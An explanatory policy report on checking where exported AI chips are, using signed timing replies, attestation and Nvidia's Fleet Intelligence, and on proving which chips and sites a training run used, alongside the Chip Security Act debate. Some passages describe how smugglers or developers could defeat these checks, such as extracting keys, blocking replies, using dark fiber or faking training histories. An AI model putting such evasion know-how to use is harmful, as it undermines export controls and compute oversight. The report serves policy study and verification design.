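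BIS learns of smuggling mainly from trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and checks abroad. A chip could add evidence that depends much less on trusting people, because it can hold a secret key and its signals can't travel faster than light. Network researchers have used timing to locate computers since at least 2004. Brass and Aarne proposed using it for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips*, published in 2024 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They thought chip makers could probably do this with software alone. By December 2026, Congress was close to passing a bill that could make such checks compulsory for exported chips.

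### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based verification relies on a landmark server, a trusted server at a known place. Suppose a Malaysian company says that one of its chips is in Johor, across a narrow strait from Singapore, and a landmark in Singapore checks this:

1. Before selling the chip, the manufacturer gives it a private key, a secret number that never leaves the chip. The manufacturer keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but can't produce them.
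2. The landmark sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the challenge with its private key and sends the result back.
4. The landmark stops the clock when the reply arrives, and uses the public key to check the signature.

Without the signature, any computer in Johor could answer while the chip was in Shenzhen. The challenge also has to be new each time. If the company could predict it, the chip could sign the answer in advance, and a computer in Johor could send it when the challenge arrived. The Johor computer could also forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, but the round trip would add to the measured time.

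Let T be the time on the landmark's clock, p the time the chip took to sign, and v the speed of the signal. The signal was traveling for T − p, and in that time it covered the distance d between the landmark and the chip twice. It may also have taken a detour or waited in a queue, so the distance could be shorter than the travel time suggests, but it can't be longer:

d ≤ v × (T − p) / 2

Light in an optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond (ms). If the round trip between a landmark in Singapore and the chip takes 2 ms, excluding the time for signing, the chip is within 200 km of the landmark and can't be in China. If it takes 30 ms, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the landmark can't rule out southern China.

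Fiber is not the fastest way to send a signal, though. Light travels at about 300 km per ms in a vacuum, and radio signals through the air are almost as fast. Somebody who built a chain of radio links could therefore beat a limit based on fiber. Using the speed of light in a vacuum is safer but makes every circle half as wide again. The nearest large piece of Chinese territory, the island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, which gives these results:

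| Travel time, there and back | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Does it rule out Hainan? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | 300 km | Yes |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | 2,250 km | Only if the signal can't travel faster than in fiber |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | 4,500 km | No |

The time for signing needs similar caution. If the landmark's operator subtracts 5 ms for signing but the chip needs only 1 ms, the calculated limit on the chip's distance will be 400 km too short at fiber speed. The operator should therefore subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could possibly sign, or subtract nothing, which loosens the limit but never makes it wrong.

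A slow reply to one landmark may not matter if another gets a fast one. Suppose the cable to Singapore is congested, but a landmark in Jakarta receives the chip's reply in 12 ms. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chip must be within 1,800 km of Jakarta, and Hainan is about 2,700 km away. Jakarta works well as a landmark here because it is on the far side of Johor from China, so the reply can be several milliseconds late and still rule China out. When several landmarks get fast replies, each reply places the chip within a circle on the map, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

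A chip's response time limits how far away it can be, because signals can't travel faster than light. So a fast reply to a server in Singapore can show that a chip is near Singapore. A slow reply can't show that the chip is in China, because anyone can delay a nearby chip's reply. Timing can therefore help an owner prove that a chip is where it should be, but it is much less useful for finding a chip that its owner wants to hide.

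### Stolen keys, distant landmarks and silent chips

The method depends on the private key staying in the chip. If a smuggler extracts it, a cheap computer in Johor can sign the challenges while the chip works in Shenzhen, and the timing will look right. Extracting keys one by one would be slow for a smuggler with 10,000 chips. A design flaw that exposed the keys of a whole generation of chips, or a theft of keys from the manufacturer, would be far more serious. Brass and Aarne think timing would deter most smugglers but that technically advanced ones could still manipulate it.

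Landmarks also have to be close to the chips. A landmark 1,500 km away can't show that a chip is within 1,000 km of it, however good the connection. Alpay and Alpay's tests on rented machines gave much more precise results with more vantage points. Somebody has to secure the landmarks too, because a government that controlled one could alter its clock or the results it sent back.

Some operators may want to narrow the circles by using typical delays instead of the physical limit. Brass and Aarne point out that an adversary could get around this by using dark fiber, meaning private cables with no other traffic to slow the signal. If ordinary internet traffic usually takes 30 ms to travel 1,500 km and back, a chip answering in 30 ms would seem to be about 1,500 km away, but over dark fiber it could be almost twice as far. Such estimates are fine for deciding which sites to inspect first, but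 only distances calculated from the physical limit count as proof against a well-equipped adversary.

A smuggler's easiest option is to stop the chip from responding. Training a model requires fast connections between the chips but no connection to the outside world, so a data center in Shenzhen can block every challenge and keep training. BIS would know only that some chips had stopped responding, which also happens to legally held chips when machines break down or sit in warehouses. Suppose 2 percent of 100,000 legally held chips are offline on a given day. If smugglers then take 500 of the working chips and block their responses, the number not responding rises from 2,000 to 2,500, and someone has to work out which of them were smuggled.

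Brass and Aarne suggest that a central registry of each chip's serial number, buyer and intended location would help. BIS could then see if most of the chips that don't respond had been sold to the same company. They also mention "region locking", in which a chip shuts down or loses some of its capabilities if nobody can verify its location. This would deal directly with chips that don't respond, but it would give someone the power to disable a customer's computers from abroad, which checking location by timing alone doesn't require.

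### Satellite positioning and self-reporting

GPS seems the obvious way to locate anything, and it is much more precise than timing. But a GPS receiver works out its own position and then reports it, and Brass and Aarne say that about $200 is enough to feed one false signals. Satellite signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data center, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes. The paper's figures for accuracy compare as follows, with the owner's statement added:

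| Method | Typical accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning | 3 to 100 m | Easy to fake, and unreliable indoors |
| Nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi routers | 50 to 500 m in most cities | Relies on insecure public equipment, and usually needs an antenna on the chip |
| Ping-based verification | 10 to 1,000 km | Needs secure landmarks near the chip |
| The owner's statement | As precise as the owner likes | The owner may lie or be mistaken |

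A digital signature doesn't make a self-reported location reliable. Many recent AI chips support remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running. The signature proves which chip sent the statement, but if the location in it comes from a settings file, an engineer could enter "Johor" for a chip in Shenzhen and the chip would still sign it. In ping-based verification, the landmark uses its own clock to calculate how far away the chip could be, so the chip doesn't need to report its location.

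Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an older approach, in which employees watched the chips being made, followed them to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. This is expensive and open to abuse, and it shows only where the chips arrived.

### CSET's assessment

In September 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, a detailed comparison of physical inspections, inspections by video or mail, inventory tools and several kinds of geolocation. They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four criteria. The rest fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

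Timing checks can be repeated far more often than inspections, which is their clearest advantage. A signed reply shows only where a chip was at one moment, and someone could truck the server away the next day. A landmark can send a new challenge every hour at almost no cost, but inspectors can't visit Johor that often.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would detect per dollar. Physical inspections did not outperform ping-based verification in any of them. The scenarios all come from one model, so a mistake in it could affect them all, but the result doesn't depend on a single guess about prices or the amount of smuggling. CSET still sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up on suspicious replies.

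CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than earlier estimates. Brass and Aarne thought a software solution would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to Transformer, IAPS has also estimated that landmarks near the world's major data centers would require 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, not including the cost of following up leads. Even the higher figure is a small fraction of the cost of building one large AI data center.

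The study's claims about the benefits are more cautious. Location verification would give BIS leads and force smugglers to spend money on getting around it, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. Regular checks on a large share of exported chips would at least give BIS a count of those that didn't respond or were in the wrong place. BIS now knows only about the cases that are discovered.

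Accuracy is a more serious limit for verifying training runs. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's figure that the method is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best. At fiber speed, a third of a millisecond of unexplained delay can cause an error of that size. A circle 32 km in radius can include data centers in Singapore, Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia, so timing may rule out China without showing which of these three countries a chip is in.

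The timing check works better in the middle of a large country. Suppose a developer says it is training a model in Texas, and each of its chips replies to a landmark server in Dallas within 3 ms. Even if the signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the chips must be within 450 km of Dallas. Mexico is more than 500 km away, so the chips must be in the United States. They could be in Oklahoma instead of Texas, but few rules would depend on that. The developer also wants the check to succeed, so it has no reason to stop the chips from replying.

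CSET recommends that BIS let companies choose a method at first, as long as it meets the four criteria, and decide after a test period whether to require a particular one. It also wants a single body made responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. Without one, a legal sale from Johor to Jakarta would look like smuggling if nobody updated the records. Smugglers could also exploit the confusion. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS, told Transformer that smugglers often import chips legally through a shell company in a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and ship them to China, after which the company disappears. If that company had been responsible for reporting the chips' location, nobody would be left to do it.

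To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET proposes that a BIS-certified third party run the landmarks and the servers that collect the results. TikTok's arrangement with NCC Group lacks this separation.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Tests on real chips have answered some early doubts. The H100 prototype in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* was rudimentary, but Transformer reports that a demonstration on H100s used Google's ordinary cloud servers as landmarks. A full system might therefore need less new equipment than the estimate of 100 to 500 servers implies. James Petrie, a computer security expert at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told Transformer that Nvidia's documentation shows the necessary key is already in its processors.

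Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Customers can use it for free to monitor their chips' health and location and to check for tampering. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the tool estimates location from communication delays and server telemetry. When Reuters asked at the time whether the technology could prevent smuggling, Nvidia would not say.

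A year later, on November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence records are used in BIS audits, and that Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners.

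The tool now covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. That is a reasonable test of whether the software works on a large scale, but only about as many chips as OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. In its announcement, Nvidia didn't give a date for the new requirement or say which chips it covers. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia also hasn't said what will happen to companies that refuse.

Voltgrid News, relaying another outlet, reports that Nvidia supports attestation in the tool only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which are newer than the H100. If so, an outsider can't rely much on data the tool collects from an H100. Nvidia could perhaps extend attestation to the H100, since the prototype suggests that the chip's hardware isn't the obstacle.

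Nvidia is also checking its own customers. It has a reason to avoid being caught up in smuggling, but it loses sales if it finds too much. CSET's proposal for independently run servers is meant to avoid this kind of conflict. Some sellers welcome Nvidia's tool anyway. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a server company with a hub in Malaysia, worries that the new US rules are "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped get its customers approved.

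### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House of Representatives. The bill would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip.

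The bill allows methods other than timing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options in the draft: facility inspections, company statements, and ping-based signals. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which also accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Any one mechanism is enough, and the Commerce Department decides which. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that a company expecting a periodic visit can move the evidence before the inspectors arrive.

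The choice of mechanism could matter more than anything else in the bill. If the department accepted a company's statement, the result would resemble a transfer-impact assessment, in which a document gives a location that nobody has to check. If the department also required timed replies, the statement would have to match a measurement.

The original bill gave the department 180 days from enactment to introduce the requirement, and the March 2026 version gives it a year. The requirement must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. If Congress keeps the one-year deadline and the president signs the bill in December 2026, the requirement would have to be in place by December 2027. Rehman considers this far too slow, given how quickly AI is advancing.

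Congressional leaders plan to pass the act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On December 3, 2026, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval the leaders needed. As of December 4, they had not released the final text, so its deadline and list of mechanisms could still differ from the March version. Both chambers still had to vote on the bill.

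On a plain reading, the March text leaves out two large groups of chips: those already abroad that stay with the same owner in the same country, and those that never leave the United States, such as the chips OpenAI says it used in Texas. Nvidia's new requirement has a similar gap, because it applies only to neoclouds outside the United States. An American developer could use the same technology to prove where it had trained a model, but neither measure would require it to.

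### The dispute over the bill

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, has opposed the bill from early on. In July 2025 the association and TechNet, another industry group, asked the House Foreign Affairs Committee to reconsider the tracking requirements, which they called "burdensome". They wanted a full review of feasibility and technical standards before Congress legislated, and warned that the measures could cost too much without achieving their goals. In March 2026 the association called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

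Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia told him something different. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that company representatives had discussed the technical questions with him and said Nvidia could implement the measures. They never put this in writing, he said, but their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

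Foster wants the bill to pass, and he is the only named source for the conversations. But the H100 demonstrations support what he says about feasibility, and less than three weeks after the interview Nvidia made its own location tool compulsory for many customers. It is therefore hard to defend calling the basic technology "untested". The association has a better case if it means a system that covers millions of chips with many owners and has to withstand determined smugglers, because nobody has tried one on that scale.

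Some critics also thought the original deadline was unrealistic, because major changes to a chip's design usually take two or three years. Petrie's point about the existing key suggests that no redesign is needed, and IAPS has estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months. The March text would also require only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law. This largely answers the objection that Congress might require something impossible, but it also gives companies a reason to argue that the stricter options aren't ready.

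Another objection is that foreign customers will distrust chips that Washington can locate. In 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's processors, the company publicly denied that they contained "kill switches" or back doors. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law at UCLA, told Marketplace (*Why would the US location track AI chips*, 2025) that compulsory tracking could backfire if the goal was to preserve American leadership in AI. Buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, whose chips are less capable but wouldn't send their location to an American regulator.

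The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that ping-based software would confirm only a chip's approximate region, not which models a customer trains or on what data. Companies like Nvidia already collect more intrusive information, such as each chip's power use and temperature. This reply addresses the worry about spying better than the worry about control. A customer who accepts that the software can't read its data may still fear that a later law will add region locking.

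Supporters also argue that tracking could lead to more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that if BIS can't check where chips go, it has to choose between broad restrictions and widespread smuggling, but that with location checks it could approve more sales. Brass and Aarne made a similar argument in 2024. The bill doesn't promise exporters anything in return, and the defense package that contains it also includes a measure that would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

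In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. But on December 3, 2026, he acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Critics also argue that knowing a chip's location is of little use without knowing who uses it. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in a Singapore server. An American company could be using it for cloud services, or a middleman linked to China could be using it, along with other chips, to train a model. In either case, the chip would return the same signed reply in the same time.

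## Can anyone prove which chips a training run used?

A timed reply can show that a chip is in Johor, but not what it is computing. To show that a developer trained a particular model on that chip, an investigator needs evidence of the computation, preferably evidence that the developer couldn't have made up afterwards.

Some of the necessary tools exist. Processors can sign statements about the software they run, and researchers have replayed pieces of small training runs to check the trainer's account of them. But a signed statement normally doesn't include a location, and a successful replay doesn't show where the original computation took place. The investigator still has to establish which machine did the computation and where that machine was.

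### What remote attestation shows

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a server in Texas is running the training program that its developer has declared. Remote attestation works like this:

1. As the server starts up, each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. The server adds each hash to a register in its security chip, usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Software can add to the register but can't remove what is already there.
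2. As in ping-based verification, the auditor sends a new random number. The TPM signs it, together with the contents of the register, using its private key.
3. The auditor checks the signature, follows a chain of certificates from the key back to the manufacturer, and compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

If everything matches, the auditor has good evidence that a genuine machine started the approved software. But the machine would sign the same report if the operator moved it from Texas to Mexico. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues call this a blind spot in how the industry thinks about secure computing (*Proof of Cloud*, 2025).

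The auditor has to trust the manufacturer to design the chip securely and protect its own keys, and also has to trust anyone with physical access to the machine. Researchers have extracted signing keys from processors by tampering with the server's memory connections, in some cases with equipment costing under $1,000. Intel and AMD state that their products aren't meant to withstand such attacks. A report from a guarded data center therefore deserves more trust than one from a site where an attacker can tamper with the machine, but the auditor can't tell from the report alone where it was produced.

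Commercial attestation protects cloud customers from each other and from the provider's software. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it falls well short of what governments would need against a state with physical access to the chips, though the gap is narrowing.

### Adding a location to the report

The obvious remedy is to put the location in the report. NIST, the US standards agency, has worked on this approach, which it calls trusted geolocation. The operator writes a location tag into a server's security chip, and the chip includes the tag in its signed report. A customer's software can then block jobs from starting on a server with the wrong tag.

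The tag is still only a recorded location, so the auditor must trust whoever wrote it and whoever could move the server afterwards. Tags are better at preventing mistakes. They could stop scheduling software from sending a job to the wrong country, which is probably a more common problem than deliberate deception.

Rezabek and colleagues take the location from the cloud provider instead. Their method, Data Center Execution Assurance, is for confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts so that the provider's software can't read it. The method combines two signed reports. One comes from the virtual machine and relies on keys from the processor's manufacturer. The other comes from the server's TPM, which the cloud provider has certified as belonging to a machine in one of its data centers.

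Having both reports isn't enough, because an operator could run the virtual machine on a server at home and forward the auditor's TPM request to an honest server at Google. Both reports would be genuine, and if the two servers had started the same software, their hashes would match. The researchers prevent this by having the virtual machine include a fingerprint of the local TPM-backed signing key in its own report. That key works only while the server is running the approved software. A report forwarded from Google would be signed with a different key, so the auditor would notice.

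Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google's cloud with Intel processors. A check took roughly 0.6 seconds, fast enough to repeat throughout a run. But the auditor has to trust the cloud provider, the maker of the TPM and Intel. The cloud provider must issue honest certificates, guard the building and make sure the keys are erased when a server leaves.

The researchers argue that a provider would lose far more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by cheating. This argument is convincing when a bank rents machines from Google, but less so when Google trains its own models on its own machines, or when the provider answers to a government that wants to hide a training run. The prototype also doesn't cover GPUs, only Intel's processors.

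The certificates often name the cloud region, but timing the TPM's replies would be a poor way to check it. The hardware TPM in the researchers' tests took about 0.55 seconds to sign a report, with wide variation, and a signal in optical fiber could circle the Earth more than twice in that time. A timing check would need a key that can sign faster, such as the one in the AI chip itself.

### Job logs and signed certificates

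Attestation at start-up reveals little about the weeks of training that follow. The job log is the natural place to look for evidence of that training, because the cluster's scheduling software records there which servers ran which job and when. If the log lists a job as running on 2,000 servers from March to June, the auditor can match those servers' serial numbers to chips whose location someone has checked.

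Logs are easy to keep and most operators already keep them, but an operator can edit them. A job's name also isn't evidence of what it computed, since a job logged as "weather-sim-7" could have trained a language model.

Baker and colleagues describe a stronger record, in which the chips sign certificates stating which code and data produced a given model. To deter a developer from deleting an incriminating certificate, each chip could keep a count of the certificates it has issued, stored so that nobody can lower it. If a chip's count is 412 and the developer hands over only 411 of its certificates, the auditor knows that one is missing.

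This would be excellent evidence if the chips were secure, but Baker and colleagues doubt that they are. They report 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in the relevant security technologies of Intel and AMD alone. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and the researchers estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

### Replaying parts of the run

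Developers of large models regularly save checkpoints, which record the state of a run, so that they can resume after a breakdown. Each training step uses a batch of data to change the model's weights slightly. An auditor who has two successive checkpoints, and the code and data used between them, can repeat that stretch of training from the first checkpoint and see whether it produces the second.

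In 2021 researchers proposed "proof of learning", a way for developers to prove how they produced a model's weights. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit made it part of a plan for enforcing rules on large training runs. Under his plan, chips would occasionally store snapshots of the weights for inspectors to retrieve, developers would keep enough records to prove how training produced those weights, and somebody would monitor the chip supply chain so that nobody could stockpile untracked chips.

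The auditor can replay a random sample of the steps instead of the whole run. If it replays 1 percent of them, a single false step has a 99 percent chance of being missed, but the chance of missing all of 500 false steps is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 percent. The developer has to commit to the record before learning which steps the auditor will choose. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer does this by publishing a hash of all the saved states after training, so any state it later hands over must match the hash.

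#### Faking a history

A dishonest developer might start with a finished model and invent a training history for it. Baker and colleagues summarize the defenses that Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud developed against this in 2023. The auditor checks that the run started from random weights and used the data in a random order, which rules out attacks that depend on carefully arranged data. The auditor also checks that each checkpoint has "memorized" the data it saw most recently, since a model does unusually well on data for a while after training on it.

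Splicing is harder to catch by sampling. A developer could attach the first half of one genuine run to the second half of another, and only the join would be false. An auditor who replays 1 percent of the steps will almost certainly miss it, so the defense has to be a test that takes little enough compute to run on every step.

A developer could also disguise where it trained a model. It could secretly train the model in Malaysia, then run a program in Texas that looks like training but loads the finished weights from numbers hidden in its "data". The log, the chips and the checkpoints in Texas would all be real. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring the code to have the structure of ordinary training, so that it can change the weights only through the usual small corrections. They acknowledge that researchers have done only limited experiments on such defenses and that new attacks are possible.

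Honest developers can fail the test too, because two runs of the same program can give slightly different weights. GPUs add long lists of numbers in varying order and round as they go, so the totals can differ. The auditor must either allow for small differences, which leaves some room for cheating, or ask the developer to use a fixed order, which slows training.

#### What it costs

Recording every layer of a model at every step would take far too much storage. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore divides the computation into blocks and stores only the values at their boundaries. The auditor can recompute any block from its stored input and check that the result matches the stored output, which is also the input of the next block.

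*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that takes a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays a random sample of updates during training. Anyone trying to get past the fingerprint would have to alter many weights, which makes replay more likely to expose the cheating. Checking 1 percent of updates detected data tampering with near certainty whenever the tampering was extensive enough to seriously affect the model. Choi's method was fast but couldn't reliably detect data that the trainer had secretly added.

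Liu and Sharma want to make published research more trustworthy, and an academic who exaggerates a result is a much weaker opponent than a government. Their software runs on the trainer's own machine and relies on a deliberately scrambled program. They assume the trainer can't forge this program or take it apart, but a state's intelligence service might be able to.

Zero-knowledge proofs avoid that assumption. They show mathematically that a computation was performed correctly, without revealing the private data or the model. But they take a long time to generate. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single step of fine-tuning (light further training of a finished model) takes two to four minutes on a data-center GPU. At the same ratio of proof time to training time, proving every step of a 90-day run on the same hardware would take almost 250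 years.

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, think that sampling can avoid most of this cost. In their design, the developer publishes hashes of its intermediate results during the run. When an auditor challenges a step, the developer repeats it on ordinary GPUs and proves only that randomly chosen parts of the result are correct and match the hashes. Most of the extra cost during training comes from making the GPUs give identical results each time. The three approaches compare as follows:

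| Approach | Size of model | Extra cost | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints and replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion parameters, on two GPUs | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Experiment |
| Zero-knowledge proof of every fine-tuning step (reviewed by Xia and colleagues) | 3 to 13 billion parameters, on one GPU | About 1,000 times the time of the step | Experiment |
| Published hashes and sampled proofs (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | 405 billion parameters | About 2–10% of a $100 million training budget | Estimate for a system that nobody has built |

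The estimate of 2–10 percent does not include producing the proofs. It assumes a fairly simple model and a way of dividing the work between chips that is easy to make repeatable. The designers expect a working demonstration to take about three years. Storage is manageable if the auditor asks promptly, since one copy of the weights takes 810 gigabytes and copies from 100 steps take 81 terabytes. To answer questions about any step in a run of several months, the developer would have to keep every copy or be able to recreate it exactly.

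### Monitoring the network

Even a perfect replay wouldn't show where the original computation took place. A developer could train in Malaysia, keep impeccable records and claim they came from a run in Texas. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues therefore want an independent witness in the data center.

One proposed method uses a network tap, a device that copies the data passing between servers. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results. The auditor would own the tap, which would compute hashes of this traffic. Later the auditor would pick a training step, have the developer replay it, and check that the replay produced the same traffic. If the tap was in Texas, a match would be strong evidence that servers in Texas exchanged that data when the hashes were computed.

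Taps come closest to proving which machines took part, because a single observation links the computation, the hardware and the place. They are the main source of evidence in a system for rival states that Cankaya proposes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The developer keeps the recorded data and gives the other side only signed hashes. Inspectors can later ask the developer to feed randomly chosen records into a secure computer that outputs only an agreed answer. Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

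Taps have serious practical limits. According to Baker and colleagues, a tap between servers may have to handle about 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds. It can therefore keep only samples or hashes. Traffic between chips inside a server is roughly ten times heavier and much harder to intercept. Encryption can also make the data unreadable unless the developer shares the keys.

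Someone also has to guard the tap and the building. A developer could compute the results elsewhere and send them to the servers in Texas to pass around, so the auditor would have to monitor the cables entering the site too. Cankaya assumes continuous physical monitoring for this reason. An auditor with people or cameras on site already knows where the building is, so the tap is useful for showing what the machines inside were doing.

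### Comparing declared work with capacity

Compute accounting depends on knowing how much computing a data center did and how much of it the declared jobs account for. Baker and colleagues describe three approaches that use sensors outside the chips. An auditor can count the hours the chips were active and compare them with the hours the declared jobs should have taken. The auditor can also estimate the number of operations from measurements such as power use, and may be able to check whether the pattern of power use over time fits the declared jobs.

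The comparison of hours depends on how efficiently the chips worked:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × efficiency)

Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations on 16,384 H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 3.6 × 10^18 16-bit operations an hour. If the chips ran at 40 percent of that peak, training would have taken about 26.7 million chip-hours, or 68 days on the whole cluster. At 50 percent, it would have taken only 21.3 million chip-hours.

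Suppose the developer declares an efficiency of 40 percent but achieved 50. The auditor will think the job accounts for the whole 68 days, when the developer had 5.3 million chip-hours to use for something else, equal to about 3,300 of the chips for the entire period. If the auditor instead assumes 50 percent and the chips really ran at 40, an honest developer will seem to be hiding the same amount.

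Baker and colleagues note that efficiency varies from below 1 percent to around 90 percent depending on the job and the hardware. A developer could also make a small job look large by padding its declared code with useless calculations and skipping them in practice. Replaying samples and timing them would help catch this. For now, though, the researchers think external sensors suit agreements in which a small undeclared share of computing is tolerable.

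A developer that only wants credit for training in Texas has little reason to pad its code, so accounting is more useful for the data centers that supposedly took no part in the run.

### When a run has several sites

The simplest way to spread a training run over several data centers is to give each site a full copy of the model and a different share of the data. Each site computes how its data should change the weights. The sites then exchange these changes, and each applies the average to its copy. After the first exchange, every copy of the model depends on the work of every site.

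The exchange requires a lot of traffic. For a model with 405 billion parameters in 16-bit form, one set of corrections is about 810 gigabytes, which takes about 6.5 seconds to send over a link of one terabit per second. Distant sites can save time by training separately for a while before combining their results. If they combine results only every 100 steps, the transfer adds less than a tenth of a second per step on average, although the model may learn less from each step.

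Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 may each have been trained on clusters that were next to each other or in different states, so these examples don't show how widely developers spread their largest runs.

If a run uses several distant sites, its location has to be given as a list of sites. For example, 60,000 chips in Texas might take part from March to July and do 70 percent of the work, while 30,000 chips in Ohio join in May. Anyone writing a rule for models "trained in the United States" would have to decide whether it still applied to a model if one small site was abroad. The evidence would also have to come from every site, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design doesn't yet cover runs in more than one data center, though they expect to be able to extend it.

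### Why a complete list is harder to verify

The developer has good reason to help an auditor check the Texas entry, but if it left out a site in Malaysia, it won't help the auditor discover the omission.

The most promising approach is to trace the finished model back through its training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes attaching secure monitoring processors to AI chips and describes signed "receipts" that accompany every intermediate result. Each receipt records how much computation went into the result, and an auditor can follow the receipts back to the random numbers from which training began. The proposal uses them to add up the total computation. If each receipt also identified the chip that issued it, the receipts would show which machines were used. A missing site would then leave a gap in the record, so auditors would not have to search the world for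 it.

The trail works only if every chip involved can issue receipts, and most of today's chips can't. Computing done elsewhere can also enter a run as data. If a model in Malaysia generates a billion pages of text for a training run in Texas, the pages arrive as ordinary files, and every later step will have a valid receipt. Baker and colleagues suggest asking developers to show where their data came from, including the programs that produced any synthetic text. But for a large dataset, that means tracing many files through suppliers who may keep poor records.

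The auditor can also try to show that other data centers could not have taken part. Scher and Thiergart favor limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but only a slow external one, fast enough to send text to users but not to exchange training corrections efficiently. An inspector could check the wiring without seeing any code. The limits would work less well against training methods that rarely exchange corrections, and they would hinder legitimate large jobs.

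*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, aims for a similar result without stopping a data center from serving users or making it reveal confidential information. It argues that answering users is naturally "compartmentalized" in a way that frontier training can't be, and proposes protocols for checking which of the two a data center is doing. If the protocols prove reliable, a company in Norway could show that its machines weren't secretly part of someone else's training run while keeping its customers' work private.

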